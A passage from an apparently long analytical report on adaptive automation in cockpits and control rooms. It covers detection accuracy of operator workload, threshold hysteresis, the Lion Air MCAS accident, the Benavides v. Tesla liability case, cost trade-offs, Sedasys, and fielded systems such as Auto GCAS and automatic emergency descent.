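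The 2% is an assumption, so the table is not a forecast. Errors would also come in runs, because an index averaged over 30 seconds changes slowly, so the pilot might experience fewer than 59 interruptions, but longer ones. A designer could raise the threshold to reduce false triggers, but the system would then miss more of the real overload. Combining triggers is more promising. Johnson describes recent systems that switch only if performance has dropped and workload is also high. But the fourth row is calculated as if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, and a pilot who is talking, moving or trying out a new technique might mislead both.

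### How well machines can read an operator

The accuracy of 90% is high compared with published results. The threshold that Aricò and colleagues set for each student in Toulouse sorted about 75% of the calibration data correctly, the accuracy in the table's second row. That figure measures how well the index separated easy from hard traffic under conditions the researchers had arranged, not how well it would pick out the few minutes in a working day when a controller is overloaded.

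In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tried the harder task of estimating how well people understood what was going on. Thirty-one participants, seven of whom had flown aircraft, did a 24-minute session on a modified Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They wore sensors that recorded brain activity (electrical signals and blood oxygen), eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The session stopped twelve times at unpredictable moments, the screen went blank, and they answered 18 yes-or-no questions about the flight. A third of the questions tested whether they had noticed something, a third whether they understood it and a third whether they could say what would happen next.

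The researchers then tested how well models built on the sensor readings predicted the scores. Their measure was

Q² = 1 − (model's squared error on data it was not fitted to) / (squared error from always guessing the average).

On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.14 for noticing, 0.00 for understanding, 0.26 for anticipating and 0.36 for the total. Even for the total, the typical error was about 80% as large as if the researchers had guessed the average every time. The models did better than versions built on shuffled scores, so the signals contain some information. Electrical brain signals and eye movements were the most useful. The researchers conceded that the full set of sensors might be too obtrusive for real work, but a smaller set could keep most of the performance.

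These figures cannot be converted into a percentage of correct triggers, because Smith and colleagues predicted a situation awareness score rather than trying to detect overload. But even with good equipment and a short laboratory session, the figures are far from the required reliability shown in the table.

Smith and colleagues also raise a problem that better sensors would not solve. An operator whose awareness is slipping may need more of the work back to become involved again. If awareness has fallen critically low, however, the machine may need to take tasks over, because the operator is likely to make mistakes. The right response therefore reverses at some point as awareness falls, and an operator who cannot see the awareness reading would find it hard to guess whether the system will hand tasks back or take them over.

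Most aviation research has not yet tested such a response. Vogl and colleagues screened the aviation literature from 2014 to 2023 and retrieved 133 articles that seemed relevant. Most were reviews, design specifications or discussions of how monitoring the pilot might one day drive adaptive automation, and only 13 used adaptive automation. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* still treats usable models of a pilot's intent, attention, workload and capacity as a requirement for autonomous aircraft systems.

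### Readings that hover at the threshold

Even an accurate reading causes trouble if it stays close to the threshold that triggers a change in automation. O'Hara and Higgins describe a system that responds to task performance. If performance drifted above and below the threshold every few seconds, the configuration would change just as often. They expect physiological triggers to be worse, because bodily signals rise and fall quickly. Johnson mentions an experiment in which the automation changed modes too often or for no clear reason, and users wondered whether it was faulty.

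Designers have two standard remedies. One is to use separate thresholds for starting and stopping, which engineers call hysteresis. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it does not keep switching on and off. The other is a minimum hold time after each change, during which the system cannot change again. The invented readings below, taken every ten seconds, show the effect of each.

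| Time | Index | One threshold, at 0.70 | On above 0.70, off below 0.50 | One threshold, 60-second hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.68 | off | off | off |
| 10 s | 0.72 | on | on | on |
| 20 s | 0.69 | off | on | on |
| 30 s | 0.71 | on | on | on |
| 40 s | 0.66 | off | on | on |
| 50 s | 0.73 | on | on | on |
| 60 s | 0.64 | off | on | on |
| 70 s | 0.58 | off | on | off |
| 80 s | 0.49 | off | off | off |

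With a single threshold the help switches six times in just over a minute. Either remedy reduces that to two.

The gap between the thresholds also has to be wide enough to allow for the effect of the help itself. Suppose the index would be *D* without help, and help lowers it by an amount *e*. The system starts helping when *D* rises above the upper threshold, and the reading then drops to *D* − *e*. If that is below the lower threshold, the system stops helping, the reading climbs back to *D*, and the cycle repeats although the work has not changed. To rule this out, the designer needs

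upper threshold − lower threshold ≥ e.

The problem is that *e* varies between people and tasks, and tends to be largest when the help is most effective, so the most useful systems need the widest gap. This is a version of the weakness that Miller and Dorneich identified in systems that rely on physiological readings alone. They mentioned hysteresis as a possible feature of displays that change by themselves, along with more direct ways of keeping the user informed.

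Using two thresholds or a hold time makes the system steadier but not necessarily easier to predict. With thresholds at 0.50 and 0.70, an index of 0.60 can mean that the help is on or off, depending on which threshold the reading crossed last. A pilot would have to know the history as well as the present value. A hold time keeps false changes in place as well as correct ones, so a pilot who has wrongly lost a task might wait a minute to get it back unless there is an override. It could also delay help for someone whose workload rises again just after the help has ended.

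Some experimenters used such asymmetric rules without discussing the principle at length. In Cabrall and colleagues' driving study, for example, the backup automation was quicker to take control than to return it. The Toulouse system instead used a single threshold and smoothed the signal by averaging.

### Not knowing which configuration is active

Even a correct, well-timed change of mode causes problems if the operator misses it. O'Hara and Higgins summarise research by Mosier and colleagues from 2013, which found that operators monitor mode changes poorly, often do not know that one has occurred, and make more errors when a system has many modes. An operator who wrongly believes the machine is handling the radio will not answer it, and one who does not realise the machine is handling it may duplicate or undo the machine's work.

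Miller and Dorneich suggested ways to limit this unpredictability in adaptive displays. Users might authorise a change, be told that one is coming or has just happened, or return quickly to the previous display. Miller and Dorneich regarded a switch that turns the whole system off as a crude remedy. It helps after a mistake, but the user also loses whatever the system was doing well.

Giving operators more explanation does not always help them. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework* proposes that pilots should know the machine's mode, intended actions and confidence, but notes that indiscriminate disclosure can add to their workload. Earlier experiments had found that more explanation usually helps people judge when to follow automated advice, though it can also make them more inclined to agree with it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) confirmed this benefit in *Adaptable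 Automation Transparency*, in which people used automated advice to control uncrewed vehicles. However, people who chose how much explanation they saw were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting.

### What happened on Lion Air flight 610

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, show what can happen when pilots do not understand why automation is acting. Barshi, Degani and colleagues' *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* concentrates on the first, Lion Air flight 610, because its crew did not know that the system at the centre of the accident existed.

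Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the 737 MAX handle like the previous model of 737. It could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. The autopilot and another automatic function could also move the stabiliser, and if either malfunctioned and kept moving it, the pilot could stop the motor by pulling back on the control column. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the designers disabled that safeguard whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back therefore stopped the stabiliser in one case but not in the other, and the crew could not see which case they were in. Barshi and colleagues note that the behaviour would seem non-deterministic to the pilot even though the designer could predict it completely.

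A sensor on the left of the aircraft gave a false reading of the angle at which the wing met the air. From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts followed. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS became active and responded to the same false reading. The captain countered each of its 21 activations with a switch on the control column, but did not mention them. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter MCAS strongly enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

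MCAS was not adaptive automation. It responded to the state of the aircraft without estimating the crew's workload, attention or intentions, and its share of the work was fixed by design. The accident also had several causes. The crew were confused before MCAS acted, and Barshi and colleagues think fear and stress probably narrowed their attention. The crew of the second aircraft had supposedly received information about MCAS, so knowing about the system was not enough by itself.

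Two features of the accident are still relevant. First, like the automation in the accident, an adaptive system acts on readings that the crew may be unable to check, and these would include readings of the crew themselves as well as the aircraft. Second, the first officer took over an aircraft that was correctly trimmed and flying, and may not have known how much work was keeping it that way. An adaptive system that returns a task after compensating for a fault without alerting the pilot could put the pilot in the same position.

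### The case for letting the operator choose

Adaptable automation avoids many of these problems because the operator makes the change and so knows when it happened and why, even if the choice was a bad one. The system does not switch in response to measurements, so a false trigger or a reading that hovers near a threshold cannot cause a change.

Miller and Dorneich reached a similar position from their experience with associate systems. They thought a machine could not save the pilot any work without taking some control, but that designers could manage this loss of control well or badly. They advised against relying too heavily on inferences about the operator's state or intentions, because highly trained people in life-threatening situations resent and resist losing control. They preferred designs in which the person and the machine share control, or in which the person varies how much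 the machine does. They presented this as personal opinion, and it is mainly evidence about military pilots, who may be less willing than other operators to give up control.

In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, which Johnson summarises, people under stress who could set the level of automation themselves (adaptable automation) managed the system more actively and felt more confident than people with adaptive automation. Adaptive automation triggered by performance sometimes caused more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either adaptable automation or adaptive automation triggered by events, though performance on the main task did not clearly differ. The results are therefore better evidence against performance triggers than against adaptive automation in general. Johnson's own meta-analysis also found performance triggers the least consistent.

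Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, suggest that a performance trigger might disappoint if it is not sensitive enough, because it then seldom changes anything. They also describe an experiment in which people found the machine's criteria for switching confusing or inappropriate, reported more workload than when they switched for themselves, and liked the machine's switching less. Participants who could choose, though, often selected the highest level of automation, which left them little to do, so letting operators choose evidently does not guarantee that they stay in the loop.

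Their own experiment tested the burden of having to choose. Twenty-four drivers aged 22 to 30 steered a simulated car at a fixed 100 km/h along a road with an overtaking section, a straight section and a series of curves. The steering had a sluggish setting, with a ratio of 25:1 between the steering wheel and the front wheels, which suited the straight road, and a quick setting of 12.5:1, which suited the curves. Each driver completed the route with each setting fixed, with automatic switching at predetermined places, and with a button for switching. In the button version, an arrow on the dashboard recommended a change at those same places.

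On the curves, drivers kept to their lane better and reported less effort when the car switched by itself. Yet many ranked automatic switching low among the four versions.

The comparison is biased towards automatic switching because the experimenters knew the road and chose the right places to switch in advance, so the trigger could not be wrong. Drivers could also see the approaching curves that it responded to. The driver steered throughout, so no task passed between driver and machine, which makes this closer to adaptive control than to adaptive automation. The experiment shows that having to choose has drawbacks even when a display recommends the right choice, and that some people still prefer to choose for themselves.

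### The objection, and some compromises

Choosing is most burdensome when the operator is busiest, and O'Hara and Higgins note that people will not use help if starting it takes more mental effort than it saves.

People may also misjudge when they need help. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites a 2009 study by Horrey, Lesch and Garabet for the point that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. It also cites a 2021 paper by de Winter and Hancock for the finding that adaptable automation improves overall performance only to a limited extent. Melman and colleagues quote a review that found substantial evidence that adaptive automation improves performance and workload, but not that adaptable automation does.

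Like the automation, operators can misjudge when they need help. An overloaded pilot may not notice the overload, and an overconfident one may notice it and refuse help. But a pilot also knows things that no sensor measures, such as a plan to turn back in two minutes. Whether the pilot or the system makes fewer mistakes probably depends on the task, and experiments have not settled the question.

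Most of the practical proposals divide the decision between the operator and the software. Pre-authorisation lets operators approve arrangements in advance, when they are not busy. Pilots of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate could do this and could also mark an arrangement as strongly preferred, which the software weighed against the expected saving in workload. To keep its behaviour predictable, the software also penalised departures from what the pilots expected and unnecessary changes to the displays when it compared configurations. As a result, it recalculated often but only occasionally changed what the crew saw.

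Delegation lets the operator assign work during operation, as a supervisor would. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) proposed a design for people controlling several uncrewed vehicles. The operator would decide how much to automate as workload and task complexity changed, and the system would adapt only the displays, selecting the information needed at each moment. This was a design proposal, so it does not show how much effort operators would spend on delegating.

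Miller and Dorneich also describe two systems, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate and Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, that pilots could tell about their plans during the flight. Pilots could say, for instance, that they did not intend to attack and wanted the system to stop helping them do so. This let them correct the machine's estimate without switching it off. Miller and Dorneich thought later systems could also record which changes each user accepted or rejected, to fit the help to that person. Such a system might make fewer mistakes, but its rules would change over time, and the operator would have to keep relearning them.

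Johnson suggests having the system ask before it steps in, as the dashboard arrow in the steering experiment did in a simple way. Under the assumptions of the base-rate example, a detector that was right 90% of the time would make about 70 suggestions in ten hours, 59 of them unnecessary. An unnecessary suggestion does less harm than an unnecessary takeover, because the pilot keeps the task. But a pilot who has dismissed dozens of suggestions may stop reading them, and answering even a correct one takes attention when the pilot most needs help.

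Another compromise lets the machine act by itself only in special circumstances. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review of how people control groups of robots, describes systems that leave the choice to the operator except when, for example, there is a hard time limit. The safety net in the Dutch naval workstation works this way, responding when the crew has not engaged a missile by a certain distance. Such a trigger removes most of the uncertainty about the operator's state, because the crew can see the missile's distance and know in advance what will happen. It does not help an operator overloaded by many small tasks without deadlines. The review leaves open when the automatic part should become active and how to combine it with the part the operator controls.

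## How much do liability and cost explain?

Responsibility for the result is harder to assign when the machine chooses a configuration than when operators choose it themselves. Manufacturers and their customers may avoid adaptive systems rather than risk having a court decide who is responsible. They may also decide that an adaptive system isn't worth the extra money, even if it is safe and operators like it.

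### Who answers when a task changes hands

Aviation rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and responsibility for the flight. Miller and Dorneich saw this as a moral reason for keeping pilots in charge of associate systems, because people who are responsible for what an aircraft does should have final control over it.

Static automation fits this principle well. A pilot who engages an autopilot has decided to use it and knows that supervising it is now part of the job. Suppose instead that an adaptive system estimates that the pilot is overloaded, takes over the radio and misses an instruction to stop climbing. The pilot had final authority throughout, but never decided to hand over the radio and may not have noticed that the system had taken it. The same difficulty arises if the system returns a task at a bad moment, because the manufacturer's software chose when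 to return it. In both cases the manufacturer can't argue, as it could with static automation, that the user chose to rely on the machine.

The FAA's 2025 framework makes the manufacturer responsible for designing and building systems that work as it intends. The pilot must conduct the flight safely with those systems, in whatever conditions arise. An airline or other certificated operator must support the pilot before and during the flight. A company that modifies a system can take over the manufacturer's responsibility for it. The FAA also discourages words such as "teaming" and "assistant" for automation, because it regards automation as a tool that people should not mistake for a colleague.

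This division of responsibility can still be applied when tasks shift between the pilot and the system. The manufacturer would be responsible for whether the trigger and the handover worked as intended, and the pilot for flying the aircraft in the state the system left it. The FAA also expects applicants for approval to design for likely pilot behaviour and to consider whether pilots might lose skills. But investigators would still have to establish which configuration was active at each moment, what reading had caused it and what the pilot could see. And if an airline adjusted the thresholds to suit its own pilots, it might count as having modified the system and take on some of the manufacturer's responsibility.

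Miller and Dorneich thought that a stricter rule applied to weapons. In their account, the laws of war require a person to make the final decision to authorise force, and a system could breach that requirement by making the decision itself or by reducing the person's control over the information behind it. If so, even an adaptive display could cause legal trouble, because hiding radar tracks from a busy officer influences what the officer decides to shoot at. But they cite no treaty or regulation for this, and navies have been less strict in practice. The Aegis system could fire by itself in one of its modes.

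The claim that liability kept adaptive automation out of service is an inference from how responsibility works. Miller and Dorneich come closest to an insider's account of its influence. They describe responsibility affecting the designs, with developers letting pilots authorise the associate's actions in advance and override them. The difficulties they report with the programmes themselves concerned integration, money and acceptance. A company that dropped a product for fear of lawsuits would have little reason to announce it, so the absence of such a case from their paper is only weak evidence against the liability explanation.

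### Benavides v. Tesla

Manufacturers can also be sued because static automation let its users stop paying attention. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steered the car and kept its distance from the car ahead but required the driver to supervise. Its cruise control kept to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not brake or warn McGee. It hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

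This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims a jury should hear. Autopilot warned drivers who seemed inattentive and locked out those who ignored too many warnings. According to the order, the car had recorded 23 lockouts in the three months McGee had owned it, many less than ten minutes apart. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. On the day of the crash, McGee had already triggered one lockout and was one warning away from another.

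Tesla argued that the driver alone had caused the crash, and McGee had admitted that watching the road was the driver's job. Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design made drivers, including McGee, complacent, and that Tesla let them use it without any training on roads for which it was not intended. Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let the jury consider defective design and failure to warn. Bloom also allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, because federal accident investigators had recommended restricting such systems to suitable roads and Tesla had not done so.

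At that stage a judge must read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so the order established only what a reasonable jury could find. The plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, had conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It put compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

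0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million,

and added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette's commentator called the result a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory but thought it might not survive an appeal. As Insurance Journal (2026) reported, Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce urged that court to reverse the judgment. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Part of the dispute is over how to calculate the limit on punitive damages, which Florida normally sets at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million in compensatory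 damages, which would allow up to $387 million. The business groups would apply it only to Tesla's share, which would allow $127.71 million and reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

Autopilot is static automation in the sense used here, because the driver switches it on and off. The case is still relevant to adaptive automation, because it concerns the defence that the user chose to rely on the machine. McGee chose to rely on Autopilot, knew the rules and broke them, but the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. If manufacturers cannot count on that defence for static automation, they lose less by giving it up for adaptive automation.

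The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists the features that the plaintiffs wanted: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable areas, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defence side, also includes inadequate driver monitoring among the design questions at trial. Adaptive systems need sensors such as a driver-monitoring camera, so a manufacturer worried about such verdicts also has a reason to move towards adaptive automation. Spread over a million cars, an award of $243 million comes to $243 a car, which can be compared with the price of a camera.

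The Chamber's brief draws the opposite lesson, warning that other companies will abandon new safety technology to avoid liability. Nobody claimed that every car needed these features, only that this one did because it already had Autopilot, so Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance. The brief is advocacy on behalf of manufacturers and insurers, and it names no product that anyone has abandoned. But it is right that courts hear about the crashes that automation failed to prevent and not about those it prevented.

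A system that measures its operator also creates evidence. The 23 lockouts helped the plaintiffs because they showed that Tesla's own equipment had recorded the misuse while Tesla let it continue. An adaptive cockpit would store far more, perhaps a reading of the pilot's workload every few seconds. Those records could show that the system helped when the pilot needed it, or that it detected an overloaded pilot and did nothing.

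A 2025 verdict cannot explain why adaptive cockpits got no further than simulators and test flights in the 1990s. Juries also sometimes side with the manufacturer. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the jury in an earlier Autopilot trial cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages against Tesla over another crash, describing Autopilot as state of the art. Bloom distinguished that case because its record contained much less evidence of what Tesla knew. The law therefore gives manufacturers incentives in both directions, and liability alone does not explain why they would choose static automation over adaptive.

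### What adapting adds to the bill

A buyer of static automation pays for the equipment, its approval and some training. An adaptive system that responds to the operator needs these and several other things.

Adaptive automation needs sensors, which someone must attach, clean and replace, and software fitted to each person. Fitting the software may be the cheaper part. In the Toulouse air traffic experiment, it took six minutes of sample traffic per student. At that rate, an airline with 5,000 pilots would need only 500 hours of simulator time. Validation would cost much more, because the airline would have to show that the fitted software still worked on a quiet night flight, or a year later. Associate programmes faced a similar expense if they wanted software that learned each pilot's habits. According to Miller and Dorneich, developers expected adjusting to individuals to be one of the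 most valuable uses of learning, but nobody had yet tested whether it was.

Training is another cost. The FAA notes that qualifying pilots costs more when aircraft differ, because habits learned on one can be wrong on another. An adaptive cockpit introduces some of that variation within a single aircraft. Its pilots have to practise doing a task by hand, supervising the machine as it does the task, and managing the change between the two. Automation might save training if pilots could stop learning the tasks it performs, but the FAA acknowledges that it has no method for deciding which skills they no longer need. An adaptive system rules out that saving, because it may return to the pilots any task it has taken over.

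The last added cost is integration, which had already given the associate programmes trouble. They found they could limit this cost with a shared model of the crew's tasks, which all the components used. The model made the system cheaper to revise when new equipment or tactics arrived, but someone had to build it first.

The gain to weigh against these costs is modest in Johnson's meta-analysis, and an unknown part of it comes from having any automation, adaptive or not. A buyer who chooses adaptive over static automation pays the extra costs only for the rest of that gain.

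These costs depend heavily on what triggers the automation. A system that responds to an event, such as an approaching missile, needs no sensors on the operator and no calibration for each individual. Expense therefore better explains the absence of systems that monitor the operator than the absence of adaptive automation as a whole.

### What the buyer compares

O'Hara and Higgins give several reasons why designers automate. Some tasks are too hard for people or demand more precision than they can manage, and designers have also hoped to reduce workload and error. Another reason is to employ fewer people, which is probably the easiest to justify in a budget. They quote Thomas, who wrote in 2012 that labour made up well over half of a typical nuclear plant's operating and maintenance cost. Thomas expected labour to become more expensive while technology generally became cheaper, making plants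 with large staffs less competitive with other sources of power. The designers of small reactors have followed this reasoning and plan for smaller crews, although the US regulator has identified reduced staffing as a potential safety issue.

Adaptive automation fits badly with the aim of reducing labour. It needs a trained person who is present and ready to take work back, and part of its purpose is to give that person more to do. Buyers can therefore see it as a more expensive system that does less of the work.

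A control room needs enough people for its busiest hours, so adaptive automation that took over tasks only in those hours might let a plant manage with a smaller crew and keep that crew occupied the rest of the time. But a plant that could prove the system reliable enough for those hours could run it all day and cut the crew further.

The buyer's comparison is a simple sum:

net value per year = wages saved + better routine work + accidents avoided − cost of the system.

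The figures in this example are invented. A plant employs 30 operators at $200,000 a year each. Static automation lets it do without six of them, but adaptive automation lets it do without only three, because people must be available when the system hands work back. The plant also faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $400 million. Adaptive automation reduces that chance by a quarter compared with static automation, which is worth 0.00025 × $400 million, or $0.1 million a year.

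| Invented figures, $ million a year | Static automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Better routine work | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Accidents avoided, compared with static | 0 | 0.1 |
| Equipment, approval and training | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Net value | 0.5 | −0.6 |

The adaptive system does better work and is safer, yet the buyer chooses the static one. Wages account for just over half of the difference in their annual value. Even if both cut six posts, the adaptive system would only break even, while the static one would still be worth $0.5 million a year.

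The ranking changes if the accident is severe enough. If an accident costs $6 billion, cutting the risk by a quarter is worth $1.5 million a year, which raises the adaptive system's net value to $0.8 million. This should make nuclear plants and airlines better customers than most. But the buyer would have to believe in a reduction in accidents that no experiment has measured, and part of an accident's cost falls on other people, whereas the effect on wages appears in the buyer's accounts the next year.

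The argument about labour does not apply to every industry. Airline rules require at least two pilots, and a single-seat fighter needs its one pilot, so neither static nor adaptive automation saves wages in those cockpits. Buyers there weigh a modest and uncertain gain against the extra cost. The Army's plans for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate suggest that it once thought the gain was worth the cost.

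### Sedasys

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, won approval for its sedation machine, Sedasys, but few hospitals bought it. Sedasys gave patients the anaesthetic propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract, monitored their vital signs, and was designed for use without an anaesthesiologist. Like a ventilator that adjusts to its patient, it was not adaptive automation as defined here. But hospitals had to decide whether a machine that still needed clinicians beside it would save them enough money, and buyers of adaptive automation face much the same decision.

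The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took five years to approve Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted propofol sedation system. The agency granted the application expedited review in April 2008, and an advisory panel recommended approval in May 2009, according to the agency's summary of the evidence (FDA, 2013). The panel wanted the label to require a team of three people during use (The Gray Sheet, *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*). The agency then rejected the machine in 2010 (AORN, *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*), and Johnson & Johnson appealed. The FDA approved it in May 2013 for light to moderate sedation of adults who were healthy or had only mild illness.

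Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) promised less risk of oversedation and faster recovery. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* put the potential market at 15 million procedures in the United States. Sales began in October 2014. By mid-2015 four hospitals were using the machine, according to Gizmodo, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016.

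The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, compiled mostly from press and official reports, attributes the machine's failure to a lack of demand. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had argued that a machine could not match the care of a trained professional. The machine was also approved for too few procedures. To win approval, the manufacturer had accepted a safety limit that let the machine lower the dose by itself but required a clinician to raise it. The centre concludes that the machine was not financially worthwhile for most hospitals.

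The need for approval did not finally stop Sedasys, but the conditions of approval raised its effective cost to buyers. Each condition that made the machine safer also left more work for people. A hospital would still have needed anaesthesiologists for its sicker patients and for other operations, so it could probably have bought the machine without saving any salaries.

AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reported a different explanation from Johnson & Johnson, whose spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on its other devices. *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, from Becker's ASC, mentions a wider restructuring of the device business, disappointing sales and resistance from anaesthesiologists. These explanations are compatible, since a company will consider sales when deciding which products to keep.

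The anaesthesiologists had a professional interest in the outcome as well as a concern for patients, because Sedasys was meant to work without them. Adaptive automation should meet less such resistance, since the professional stays in the room and does part of the work. For the same reason, it saves the hospital less money.

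## Which adaptive functions did reach service, and what do they share?

Regulators, pilots and buyers have accepted some systems that take over a task unasked, and several thousand aircraft now carry one. These systems are adaptive automation in the sense used here because they reallocate tasks themselves. But they do far less than the Pilot's Associate or the Dutch naval workstation was designed to do, and most of them don't intervene on an ordinary flight.

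### Pulling up before the ground

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Such crashes, in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft, caused 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. They happen when pilots black out in hard turns, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they stop noticing the ground. This last cause is a form of overload, which the Pilot's Associate was also meant to relieve.

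Auto GCAS makes no attempt to tell these causes apart. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that it compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up, at about 5g. A simplified calculation shows how late the system can leave this. Gravity cancels 1g of the pull, leaving about 4g to curve the flight path upwards, so an aircraft diving at speed *v* and angle γ needs a height of roughly

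h = v²(1 − cos γ) / 4g + v t sin γ,

where *t* is the time it takes to roll upright and start pulling. At 250 metres per second, with 1.5 seconds for the roll, a 30-degree dive needs about 400 metres and a 45-degree dive about 730 metres. The real software uses a much fuller model of the aircraft, but it too works from things the aircraft can measure or look up. Nothing in the formula describes the pilot.

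Acting late also keeps the system out of the pilot's way. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, lists as a design requirement that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots flying low on purpose normally pull up before that point, so the system seldom interferes with a pilot who is in control. Pilots can also override it. Popular Science reports on two pilots who blacked out over the Nevada test range, where the system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other. Both regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery, so they were back in control within moments, with the aircraft already climbing.

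The F-16 fleet began receiving Auto GCAS in late 2014. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both pages are probably out of date. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in 2020. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions, which would prevent about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths. These figures come from the system's developers and users, and they count only successes. How often the system interrupts pilots who do not need it would better indicate how well they tolerate it.

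Still, the Air Force accepted a system that takes control from a fighter pilot and pulls 5g, so pilots' reluctance to lose control cannot be absolute. Although the system is simple, Lockheed Martin describes almost three decades of research behind it, with flight tests on an F-16 starting in 2009.

### Descending when the cabin loses pressure

If an airliner loses cabin pressure at high altitude, its pilots may have 15 seconds or less to act usefully, according to Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023). They have to put on oxygen masks and start an emergency descent. Aviation Week's *Auto Emergency Descents* cites research in which 80% of pilots with no experience of rapid decompression waited as long as 15 seconds before responding correctly.

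Airbus (2018) announced an automated emergency descent as standard equipment on the A350-1000 and called it the first on a large commercial aircraft. When the cabin pressure falls below a set limit, the system alerts the crew. If they do not react within 15 seconds, it engages the autopilot and takes the aircraft down to a safe altitude. Pilots without oxygen may be able to act for only about that long, so the automatic part mainly protects crews who did not get their masks on in time. Crews who did can start the same descent themselves by pressing a button and extending the speed brakes, so for them the function is adaptable rather than adaptive.

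Honeywell makes a similar function for several of Dassault's Falcon business jets. According to Honeywell's *Automatic Descent Mode ADM Your Ticket to Operational Safety*, it activates when the autopilot is engaged, the aircraft is above 30,000 feet, and the cabin air is as thin as at 9,700 feet or higher. The aircraft then turns 90 degrees left, cuts its thrust to idle and descends to 15,000 feet at 10 knots below its maximum speed. The pilots' display shows "ADM", and the mode stays on until a pilot disengages the autopilot. Honeywell mentions no waiting period, but the function cannot take the controls from someone flying by hand because it works only when the autopilot is already engaged.

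According to the leader of the Airbus project, pilots around the world had asked for the function. That is the company's own account, but it contrasts with the 1970s, when pilots ridiculed adaptive automation as Rouse's group described it to them. Integration was easier than in the associate programmes, though not trivial. Airbus had to make the autopilot and the cabin pressure system work together, and spent a year linking a test bench in Toulouse to one in Hamburg so that engineers could test both systems at once.

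### Landing without the pilot

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over everything from the pilot. The Air Current traces the system's origin to the October 1999 crash of a Learjet in South Dakota, which killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five other people. The aircraft had lost cabin pressure, and its pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours before the crash. Garmin makes cockpit equipment for smaller aircraft, many of which fly with a single pilot.

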